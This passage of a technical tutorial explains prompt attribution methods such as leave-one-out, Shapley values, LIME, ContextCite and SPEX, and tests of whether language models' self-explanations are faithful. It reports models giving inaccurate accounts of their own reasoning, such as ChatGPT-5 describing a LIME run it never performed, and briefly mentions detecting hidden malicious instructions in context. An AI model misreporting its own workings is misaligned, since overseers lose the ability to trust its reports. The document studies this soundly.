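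Methods without an explicit reference are no more objective than methods with one, because they measure something different, such as how the output responds to tiny changes in an embedding. With integrated gradients and DeltaTrace, the analyst has to specify what the prompt is compared with, and can test how much the scores depend on that choice. Running DeltaTrace again with a different filler token, or with "4" in place of "5", takes another two forward passes and one backward pass. If the top-ranked words change, the first ranking depended partly on the reference.

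## Scores from removing parts of the prompt

An analyst who can't read a model's gradients can still delete part of the prompt, run the model again and record how much the target changes. Removal methods differ mainly in which deletions they try and how they turn the results into scores. Most keep the model's original response fixed and measure its log-probability after each shortened prompt. This takes one forward pass per deletion, which is much faster than generating a new response token by token.

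A prompt with three sentences and a question is small enough to try every possible deletion:

> A. The train leaves in the afternoon.
> B. The train leaves three hours after lunch.
> C. Lunch is at 1 pm.
> When does the train leave?

Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which the sentences in $S$ raise the log-probability of the answer "4 pm", compared with a prompt that contains only the question. Suppose that the eight runs give these values:

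| Sentences kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A and B each rule out the morning, so either one adds 1 nat, and both together still add only 1. C adds nothing alone, but B and C together determine the answer. A gain of 3 nats makes "4 pm" about 20 times as probable.

### Leave-one-out removal

Leave-one-out removal, or occlusion, computes the simple deletion score for each unit in turn. With $N$ for the set of all units, that score is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. Deleting A leaves $v$ at 3, while deleting B or C lowers it to 1, so the scores for A, B and C are $(0, 2, 2)$. These scores are useful for deciding whether to remove a single sentence from the current prompt, and in this example sentence A can be removed.

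The scores don't measure the effect of deleting two sentences together. The scores for B and C add up to 4, but deleting both sentences lowers $v$ by only 2, from 3 to 1.

Leave-one-out needs $n + 1$ runs for $n$ units, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. For long documents, this can take far more computation than writing the response. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several shortcuts that together can make the calculation 300 or more times faster. One is to reuse the model's internal results for the beginning that prompts share, which gave a speedup of about 1.6 times. Another is to delete whole paragraphs first and then score sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. On multi-step questions, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, but if two paragraphs state the same fact, the search may discard both.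 A third shortcut is to have smaller models score the response of a 70-billion-parameter model. The correlation with the large model's own scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that the number of runs needn't grow with the length of the prompt if the target can be written as a Taylor series whose higher terms shrink quickly. They make deletion gradual, so that a unit can be 30% removed, and expand the series around the full prompt. A backward pass gives the linear term for every unit, and derivatives along random directions give estimates of the higher terms for all units at once. Computing these derivatives requires the model's weights. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of evaluations grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$,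 and they prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. Their experiment is a proof of concept with 12 passages and a 1-billion-parameter model, and running all 12 deletions might have been faster at that scale.

### Shapley values

Leave-one-out only considers removing a sentence when all the others are present. Shapley values also consider what the sentence would contribute if some of the others were missing. One way to compute them is to add the sentences to an empty prompt in every possible order and record how much each raises $v$ when it arrives:

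| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **1.5** | **1.0** |

Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the set $S$ of units already present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

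The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ come before $i$.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

- Completeness, as with integrated gradients: here the scores add up to 3.
- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every set of other units get equal scores.
- Dummy: a unit that never makes a difference gets zero.
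- Additivity: if the target is the sum of two quantities, each score is the sum of the scores for those quantities.

Additivity lets an analyst compute contrastive scores by subtraction, as with deletion. Leave-one-out fails completeness, since its scores add up to 4.

The two methods disagree because the sentences interact. One can write $v$ exactly as

$$v = A + B - AB + 2BC$$

where each letter is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if not. The term $-AB$ records that A and B are redundant, and $2BC$ records the extra gain from combining B with C. Leave-one-out gives every sentence the full amount of each term it belongs to, so both B and C get the whole 2, and A gets $1 - 1 = 0$. Shapley values split each term equally among its members, so A gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and C gets 1.

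Both answers are valid. Leave-one-out is the better choice for shortening the prompt, because it correctly shows that A is unnecessary as long as B stays. Shapley values are better for sharing credit among the sentences without giving any of them priority, for example to pay the people who supplied them. They give A some credit because it would have helped if B had been missing. The Shapley formula can also score other units, such as labeling functions or reasoning steps.

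The exact calculation needs $2^n$ runs, which is 8 for the train prompt, about a million for 20 sentences, and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ for 98. In practice, analysts average over a random sample of orders or use regression.

### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

LIME deletes random subsets of units and fits a linear formula to the results. Let $z_j$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which units the $j$-th deletion kept. The fit minimizes

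$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \pi_j \Big( F(z_j) - b - \sum_i w_i z_{j,i} \Big)^2$$

where $F$ is the target, $b$ is a constant, and $\pi_j$ usually gives more weight to prompts close to the original. The weight $w_i$ becomes the score of unit $i$. This needs $m$ runs, and the analyst chooses $m$. The standard LIME software uses 5,000 by default, as Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) note in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*

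Fitting all eight values of the train example with equal weights gives

$$\hat v = -0.25 + 0.5A + 1.5B + 1.0C$$

These are the Shapley values again. They match in this example because no term involves all three sentences at once. More generally, the regression always returns the Shapley values if $\pi_j$ takes a particular form that depends only on how many units remain, and the formula is required to match $v$ exactly for the empty and full prompts. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, uses this fact.

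Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the regression to prompts that include long documents. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences and keep the question and the model's response fixed.
2. Delete a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and compute the probability $p$ of the response.
3. Convert $p$ to $g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1, but a linear formula can, and this transformation removes the limits.
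4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then choose the weights that minimize the average squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$. This kind of regression is called LASSO.
5. Report the weights as scores.

The penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero. In the train example, a penalty that shrinks each weight by 0.5 would change $(0.5, 1.5, 1.0)$ to $(0, 1.0, 0.5)$, and A would drop out. The penalty is also why ContextCite needs so few runs. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the context is a 98-sentence article on Antarctica, and they fit the formula to just 32 deletions. Thirty-two equations normally can't determine 98 unknown weights, but they can if nearly all the weights are zero, and here two sentences accounted for most of the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that responses often depend on only a handful of sentences, even in long contexts.

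On three question-answering and summarization benchmarks, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norms, attention weights and text similarity. The comparison measured how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions and how much the response's log-probability fell without the top-ranked sentences. Attention weights came close on one model and did poorly on the other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the sentence containing them first more than 95% of the time.

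A sentence with a high score contributed to the response but doesn't necessarily support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the misread sentence should get a high score. Each new response also needs its own deletions and regression, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out. The method proposed there avoids this by learning once how to turn attention weights into scores that predict the effects of deletions.

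### What to put in the gap, and how much to remove

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text. Replacing it with mask tokens preserves the length of the prompt, but the earlier objection to blank fillers applies. Liaw and colleagues instead block all other tokens from attending to the removed ones, which requires no filler and keeps the remaining tokens in their positions.

Replacing the text with other real text keeps the prompt readable, but the score then depends on how the replacement is chosen. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacements drawn without regard to the remaining text from replacements that fit it. The two are equivalent only if the parts of the input are independent. If the analyst removes one mention of the boxes from the problem that says twice that there are 3, a replacement that fits the rest will nearly always put the 3 back, so the score will be close to zero. A replacement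 drawn independently might produce a problem with 3 boxes in one place and 8 in another. The method of Shilpika and colleagues, which averages over possible tokens, uses replacements that fit. Computed in full, it requires evaluating the response once for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

Sentences are often a good compromise as the unit to remove. Single words give finer detail but take more runs, and deleting them breaks the grammar. In a few-shot prompt, it makes sense to delete each worked example whole, because removing only the answer also disrupts the format. Deleting a whole example still changes the number of examples and the mix of answers they show. Swapping in a different example avoids this, but the score then measures how much better the original is than its substitute, not how much it helps compared with leaving it out.

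The number of samples depends on how much the units interact. In the train example, B adds anything from 0 to 3 depending on the order, with a standard deviation of about 0.96. Averaging over 100 random orders gives a standard error of about 0.1, which is enough to tell B's score of 1.5 from C's 1.0. For a longer prompt with similar variation, 100 orders would be about as accurate but take many more runs:

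| Method | Runs for $n$ units | Runs for 98 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 99 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | About $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About $100n$ | About 9,700 |
| LIME with default settings | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| ContextCite in the Antarctica example | Chosen by the analyst | 32 |

With regression, a simple check is to leave some deletions out of the fit and see how well the formula predicts their effects. If the predictions are poor, more samples may help, or the formula may be too simple.

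Word-level regression on a very long document can fail completely. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran ordinary LIME with 1,000 samples on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, and then deleted the top-ranked words. The deletions had zero effect on the paper's measure for both models and both kinds of document, presumably because 1,000 samples are too few to estimate the effects of many thousands of words. The paper's own method uses a smaller model to narrow the document down to the relevant paragraphs, then to the relevant sentences. The large model then scores only the words in those sentences, with the rest of the document left in place. On the contracts, the measure rose to 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for DeepSeek V3, almost as high as the 0.49 and 0.54 reached when the large model also did the narrowing.

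### When the service returns only text

Huang and colleagues didn't have ChatGPT's log-probabilities, so they had it state its confidence from 0 to 1 along with its verdict on a movie review. They used that number as the target for leave-one-out and LIME. They reduced LIME to ten deletions per token, an average of 183 per review, but each review still took about 20 minutes. The larger problem was that removing a single word often didn't change the stated confidence, which left little basis for ranking the words.

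One can also run each prompt many times and count how often the answer appears. This measures the model's actual behavior, but it is noisy. With 100 runs per prompt and an answer that appears about half the time, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the effect of removing a crucial sentence, but not to rank the minor ones. When answers vary in wording, the analyst can measure how similar each new answer is to the original, but the choice of similarity measure also affects the scores.

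A third possibility is to give the stored prompt and response to a model whose probabilities are available. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) used open models this way to trace which earlier turns GPT-4.1 had drawn on in customer-service conversations. In their tests, the attribution methods ranked in the same order whether or not the scoring model had also written the text. Such scores, though, describe what the response depends on for the substitute model, not for the model that wrote it. The high correlations in AttriBoT came from models of the same family, and a substitute from another company might agree less.

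### Unnatural prompts and hidden duplicates

Every removal method assumes that the model's response to a prompt with parts missing reveals something about how it handled the full prompt. This assumption is fairly safe for leave-one-out with whole sentences, but much less so for Shapley values or LIME with words as units, where a typical sample lacks about half the text. The pens problem might become "Mia 3 with pens each. She away 5. many does left?" Few training texts look like this, and the model's response may reflect the garbled wording more than the arithmetic. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to judge reviews with missing words, so they added an instruction to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. This produced usable numbers, but it also added the instruction to the prompt they were explaining.

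Leave-one-out keeps the prompt closer to normal text but is the most vulnerable to redundancy. If a fact appears twice, both copies can get a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. Shapley values handle this better. If having one or both copies raises the model's output score by 3, each copy gets 1.5. But if the fact appeared ten times, each copy would get only 0.3 and could rank below a minor sentence that appears once. The analyst can avoid this by treating all the copies as one unit, if they are easy to find.

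A method has to remove two sentences together to detect that one can stand in for the other, but the more text it removes, the less the prompt resembles the model's usual input.

Redundancy is common in long conversations because models summarize earlier material. If an assistant's summary remains in the prompt, deleting the original document may barely affect the final answer. Tang and colleagues describe an airline conversation in which the assistant promised that travel insurance would cover a full refund. The promise relied on a health reason the customer had given earlier, but ordinary attribution gave its highest score to an unrelated notice that the booking had been cancelled. They therefore apply attribution repeatedly, tracing the claim to an earlier turn and that turn to the ones before it. Across four open models, this raised the share of original sources recovered from 11–38%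 to 82–94%. Language models wrote the reference answers for this test, and people checked a sample.

### Scoring combinations

As in the pens formula, the scores alone don't show the interactions. If the train sentences always added 0.5, 1.5 and 1.0 to $v$, deleting C would lower $v$ by 1, but it actually lowers $v$ by 2. The best linear formula explains about 74% of the variation among the eight values. Adding the terms $-AB$ and $2BC$ explains all of it.

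Interaction methods estimate such terms directly, but 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs and 152,096 triples, and methods that test every combination rarely get beyond about 20 units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reached about 1,000 units by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It chooses the deletions using an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy radio signals. Each important combination then leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs, which a decoding algorithm can identify without testing the combinations one by one. On long inputs, the resulting formula predicted the effect of random deletions up to 20% better than methods that score units separately.

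Kang and colleagues give the example of the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that ignore interactions between words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although neither word is praise, whereas SPEX finds that the two words matter as a pair. Another example is a trick version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got this wrong 92% of the time. Shapley scores attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX attributed them to the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be responding to the original puzzle, which is plausible, though the combination alone doesn't prove it.

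SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 units. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this roughly tenfold by also using the fact that when a combination of units is important, the smaller combinations inside it usually are too. They found on two tasks that this held for more than 80% of the combinations one unit smaller. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so they fit a set of trees to the results of random deletions and read the interactions off the trees. Averaged over four datasets, this predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO without interactions. About 200 terms were enough to describe each input.

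*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports that most interactions in language models are close to zero, so the assumption of sparsity seems reasonable. The nesting assumption is riskier. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their trees did poorly when a combination mattered but its parts didn't, as would be the case with two clues that solve a puzzle only together. Their experiments also still used many deletions, between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$. For 128 sentences, that is about 1,800 to 7,200 runs, compared with 32 for ContextCite's example.

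Whether two sentences interact also depends on the scale of the target. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1 without two sentences, 0.3 with either one, and 0.9 with both. Each sentence triples the probability, so their effects add up on the log-probability scale and the interaction is zero. On the probability scale, each sentence adds 0.2 by itself but the two together add 0.8, an interaction of 0.4. On the scale that ContextCite uses, the interaction is about 1.7. An analyst who finds a strong interaction should therefore check whether it appears on other scales too before concluding that the model combined the two sentences.

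## Asking the model which inputs mattered

Asking the model for importance scores is the way to get them that takes the least compute. After the model answers a question, the analyst asks it to list the words that mattered most or to score each word. For example, after answering "7" to the pens problem, a model might list "3 boxes", "4 pens in each" and "gives away 5". Researchers call such a reply a self-explanation. It requires no access to the weights and takes a few dozen extra tokens, whereas LIME can take thousands of runs.

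The list is plausible but may not be faithful. A model trained on human writing may produce it like any other text, by predicting what usually follows such a question. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the listed words are the ones that raised the logit of "7".

### How the request shapes the report

Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT explain its verdicts on movie reviews either by scoring every word from −1 to 1 or by naming only the few most important words. The explanation came either before or after the verdict. ChatGPT classified 92% of the 100 reviews correctly when it gave only a verdict. Accuracy was 88% when full scores followed the verdict and 85% when they preceded it. With short lists of words, it was 83% and 80%, respectively. Each gap is only a few reviews, but requesting an explanation can evidently change the answer it is meant to explain. Huang and colleagues therefore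 treated each prompt as a separate model and recomputed the occlusion and LIME scores for the full-score prompts.

An explanation can influence the verdict only if the model writes it first, because it then becomes part of the input. A model that explains afterward can pick out words that fit the verdict it has already given. Neither order guarantees faithfulness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that explaining first didn't improve faithfulness, perhaps because the tasks didn't require reasoning in advance.

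The scores also look more like a person's estimates than measurements. The reviews averaged 18 words, but ChatGPT used fewer than three distinct scores per review when it explained first, and fewer than six when it explained afterward. Most were round values such as 0.5. When Huang and colleagues put worked examples with less rounded scores in the prompt, ChatGPT copied some of those scores. One example gave "great" a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT then gave "great" exactly 0.825 in a new review.

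Newer models' rankings of which inputs mattered still depend on the prompt. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether two database records described the same item, such as a camera or a book, and had them score how much each field in the records mattered. They used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They compared the rankings from different prompts using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of fields that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, so about 80% of pairs kept their order. For Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, tau was often between 0 and 0.5, meaning that 50% to 75% of pairs kept their order. Random rankings would average 50%.

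### Removing the words that the model named

Huang and colleagues ran one of the first tests of self-reported scores. They removed the words that ChatGPT had scored highest and measured the drop in its stated confidence, then did the same with the top words from occlusion and LIME. When ChatGPT gave its verdict before its explanation, the average drop was 0.27 for the self-reported scores, 0.27 for LIME and 0.20 for occlusion. When it gave the explanation first, the drops were 0.19, 0.17 and 0.15 respectively.

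By this measure, self-reports did as well as LIME with a tiny fraction of the computation. Yet the methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered, and it would be odd for such different rankings to be equally faithful. Huang and colleagues suspected that the test couldn't separate good explanations from bad ones. Deleting a single word left the model's stated confidence unchanged for 83% of words when the model explained before answering, and for 55% when it explained afterward.

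Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a test that needs no confidence scores:

1. Ask the model for the words without which it could not classify the text.
2. Replace those words with "[REDACTED]".
3. Open a new session, so that the earlier conversation can't influence the reply, and ask for the classification again, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers.
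4. Count the explanation as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text.

They also tested two other kinds of self-explanation. In one, the model itself redacted the text, and in the other it edited the text to change its own answer. The results for five open models on four tasks followed no general pattern. On movie reviews, edits were the most faithful kind for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B and redactions for Falcon 40B. The word lists from Llama 2 70B were faithful on only two tasks, one of which used simple stories where just a couple of words matter. It made little difference whether the prompt asked what "you" or "a human" would consider important. One would expect this if the models drew on general knowledge about texts rather than knowledge about themselves.

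Madsen and colleagues point out that a failure may be due to the particular prompt. A pass is also weaker evidence than it seems. A model could pass by redacting the whole text, although they did not see this happen, or by consistently imitating human judgment when it classifies and when it explains, with no access to its own workings. Models can also give different outputs to the same input, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives as a reason not to rely on single runs. If a model calls an unedited review positive only 80% of the time, a test that counts any other answer as a pass will pass a useless explanation 20% of the time.

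A low score also needs to be compared with the highest score the model could realistically get. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) let the model name only one word, and counted the explanation as faithful if redacting that word changed the predicted label. Tulu-2 7B, an open model, scored 12% on the sentiment of tweets. The researchers also redacted every word in turn to find the one that most affected the label's probability, and redacting that word changed the label only 34% of the time. The realistic maximum was therefore nearer 34% than 100%. After training on the words found this way, the model scored 30% on new tweets. The same training usually helped on other tasks, but it lowered the score for news topics from 25% to 20%.

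### Matching records and assessing loans

Teofili and colleagues compared models' self-reports with methods that perturb the records. For each method, they removed the top-ranked 10% of fields, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and plotted how well the model still matched records. A smaller area under this curve is better because it means performance dropped sooner. Across the three models, the area for self-reports was between 0.15 and 0.32 for whole fields and between 0.13 and 0.31 for single words. The area for the perturbation methods was below 0.1.

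The perturbation methods have a built-in advantage in this test. CERTA, the strongest of them, swaps in values from other records and counts how often each swap flips the prediction, which is close to what the test measures. Still, an analyst who wants to know what would change the output should prefer a method that measures changes in the output.

Claude's self-reports were also worse when its predictions were wrong. With the plain and step-by-step prompts, the area was about 0.47 worse for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Worked examples reduced the gap to 0.09, and the other two models showed almost no gap. The gap makes Claude's self-reports less useful for debugging, because wrong answers are the ones that need explaining.

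Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had produced their scores, and read 20 replies from each:

- ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME, complete with formulas, although it had run no perturbations. Some of its replies called the scores "illustrative placeholders".
- Claude described a rule of thumb: fields that differ between the records get positive scores, fields that match get negative scores, and the size depends on how informative the field usually is. It added that it had not actually run LIME, and its account was the same in all 20 replies.
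- Llama described a different procedure from one record to the next, including word overlap, embedding similarity and alphabetical distance.

Claude's account is the most believable, but it is also generated text. One could check whether its scores follow the stated rule. Even if they do, the rule explains how Claude filled in the table of scores, not how it decided that two records matched.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used SHAP values as the standard for checking models' own reports of how inputs affected their estimates. Three open models estimated the probability that a borrower would repay a loan, given 21 features. Computing the SHAP values took about 440 model calls per loan, or 110,000 for the sample of 250 loans. All three models reported that a higher ratio of debt to income makes repayment less likely. For Gemma-2-9B, however,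 the SHAP values showed that high ratios raised the estimated probability of repayment.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to four models and three tasks: predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of professional licenses. Each model labeled the impact of each numerical feature as positive, neutral or negative. A second label came from the correlation between the feature's SHAP values and its actual values: positive above 0.1, negative below −0.1 and neutral in between. Random guessing would give 33% agreement.

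| Model | Agreement, label only | Agreement, label with a short rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

AlMarri and colleagues report that asking for a rationale helped consistently. But their percentages are averages over the tasks, which had only 47 features in total. In raw counts, the rationale added four matches for Gemma, three for Qwen, two for Mistral and none for Llama.

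AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models respond to the names of the features, so that a word like "profit" sounds favorable regardless of how the model uses the number. Replacing the names with neutral labels would test this. The wording of the question may also contribute. In the bankruptcy task, the "positive" class is going bankrupt, so a reply that profit has a positive impact might mean that profit is good for the company. In both studies, this question named a feature without showing a record, so the replies are general statements about finance and can't show whether a model can explain a particular decision.

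In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, Li, Xu and Li (2025) tested nine models on 15 datasets, comparing the features each model claimed to rely on with the effect of leaving features out. They found similar mismatches. Some models predicted accurately but misreported what they relied on, and only a few did well at both.

### Comparing the answer with its explanation

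Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, scored the words of each question twice. The target was the log-probability of the answer the first time and the log-probability of the whole explanation the second time. They then compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $d_i$ is the difference between word $i$'s two ranks. If four words rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 4 for the explanation, then $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

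Admoni and colleagues applied this to more than 85,000 multiple-choice answers from two Llama models, with five explanations per answer. On a set of commonsense questions, the average correlation for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of integrated gradients. The correlation varied widely among the five explanations of a single answer. With LIME, the worst explanation averaged 0.05 and the best averaged 0.32. Correlations were nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers.

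They also trained the models on pairs of explanations, using a method that raises the probability of the more consistent one relative to the other. With LIME, this raised the average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21, while training on the better explanations alone lowered it to 0.11. The gains mostly didn't carry over from one attribution method to another. Whether an explanation counts as consistent depends heavily on the attribution method. The most consistent of the five explanations was the same under LIME and integrated gradients only about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

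A high correlation shows that the same words in the question supported both the answer and the explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is true. An explanation could depend on the word "sails" as strongly as the answer does and still misdescribe how "sails" affected the answer.

### Reports that match measured weights

The best evidence in favor of self-reports comes from an experiment in which the researchers set the correct explanations themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height, and always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights.

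Plunkett and colleagues used a fresh set of choices to estimate the weights that two models had learned, and asked the models to report those weights in separate conversations. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. Common sense doesn't explain this, since the original models, which had not learned these weights, gave reports that correlated with them at only 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

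These reports contain real information about the models' behavior, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that they may not come from observing a decision. Training on Macbeth's choices could have stored a fact about Macbeth, such as a liking for high ceilings, which the model later retrieves. This may not matter for an audit while the fact and the behavior agree, but it would matter if later training changed the choices without changing the stored fact.

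*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examined the internals of models trained on a similar task. The internal components used for deciding and for reporting were more similar in models with accurate reports than in models with inaccurate ones. This suggests that deciding and reporting share some computation, at least in this restricted setting.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a more practical standard, judging an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. Observers predicted better when they saw explanations than when they saw only the original answer. In a task about income, misleading explanations were more common for education level, but not for race, sex or age.

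### Using a self-report as a lead

Even a wrong self-report can save work by indicating which fields to test first. Ellmer, the method that Teofili and colleagues propose, collects the top-ranked fields from all three prompts and keeps the ones that appear most often. A perturbation method then tests only those fields, and Ellmer adds more if their combined scores are too low. The version built on CERTA came within about 0.01 of full CERTA on the removal test, and the Ellmer variants used roughly 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than the full methods.

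Self-reports can also leave out something that mattered, such as an applicant's name in a hiring decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) deletes any input the explanation didn't cite as a reason and asks the model again. If the explanation cited only the applicant's degree and experience, the new decision can't depend on the name. This method improved faithfulness on two datasets by two measures, but the new decision may differ from the original, which then remains unexplained.

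## Scoring labeling functions when prompts supply the labels

A developer filtering spam comments on a video site may have a hundred labeled comments and need several thousand to train a classifier. A language model can label the rest, but a single prompt rarely captures everything that makes a comment spam. The developer may therefore run ten prompts on every comment, combine the answers, and try to work out which prompts are worth keeping. Attribution here scores whole prompts by their effect on the quality of the labels, or of the classifier trained on them, across the entire dataset.

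### From votes to a classifier

The general method, programmatic weak supervision, is older than prompting. It has three stages:

1. Labeling functions look at each item and either vote for a label or abstain. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, give the example of a rule for reviews that votes "positive" if the text contains "excellent", votes "negative" if it contains "terrible", and otherwise abstains.
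2. A label model combines the votes on each item into one probable label, such as 80% spam. The simplest label model is a majority vote. Others estimate how accurate each function is, usually without any true labels.
3. An end model, typically a small neural network, learns to predict the probable labels from the items themselves. It can therefore label new items on which every function would abstain, and it runs without the functions.

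*Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) turns prompts into labeling functions by adding a label map, which converts the model's reply into a vote. One of its prompts is "Does the following comment ask the reader to do something?" A "yes" becomes a vote for spam. Any other reply becomes an abstention rather than a vote against spam, because plenty of spam makes no request.

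They took sets of hand-written rules from a public benchmark and turned each rule into a yes-or-no question. Ten rules were for spotting spam among YouTube comments, 73 for spotting spam among text messages, and 9 for deciding whether a passage describes two people as married. For comparison, they also trained an end model on the answers to one direct question, such as whether the comment is spam. The prompts in this table were given to T0++, an open model with 11 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are positive with the share of all positives that were flagged, which suits the last two tasks because positives are rare in them.

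| Task | Hand-written rules | One direct prompt | Several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube spam (accuracy) | 94.9 | 58.7 | 92.0 |
| Text-message spam (F1) | 92.4 | 83.2 | 91.8 |
| Marriages (F1) | 37.9 | 41.5 | 62.9 |

With T0++, several prompts beat one direct prompt on all three tasks. With three versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, several prompts were better for every version only on YouTube comments, and they were worse for every version on marriages. The gain on marriages with T0++ also depends on whether the direct prompt is used to train an end model. When T0++ answered the direct question about each test passage itself, it scored 63.0, as good as the nine prompts together. An end model trained on T0++'s direct answers scored 41.5, with a standard error of 13.1 over six training runs.

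Prompts also cost more to run than rules. Applying 73 prompts to 4,571 text messages takes 333,683 queries. Smith and colleagues estimated the price at $729 for the largest InstructGPT model in 2022, compared with $8 for one prompt per message. Developers can instead have a language model write the rules as code, which then runs without the model, as Lam and colleagues do for some of their functions. If they use prompts, dropping the useless ones saves money and improves the labels.

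### Accuracy weights from agreement

A label model can estimate how accurate a function is without knowing any right answers, because accurate functions tend to agree with each other. Let $a_j$ be twice the accuracy of function $j$ minus 1, so that it is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Let $m_{jk}$ be the share of items on which functions $j$ and $k$ agree minus the share on which they disagree. In a two-class task, if the functions never abstain, are equally accurate on both classes and make their errors independently, then $m_{jk} = a_j a_k$. Three functions give three such equations, and solving them yields

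$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}}$$

Every term on the right can be computed from the votes. Suppose the first and second functions agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The values of $m$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $a_1 = \sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$ and the first function is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so we have to assume that the functions do better than chance. FlyingSquid, the label model that Smith and colleagues used, works with triplets like this. Other label models estimate all the accuracies at once by choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable.

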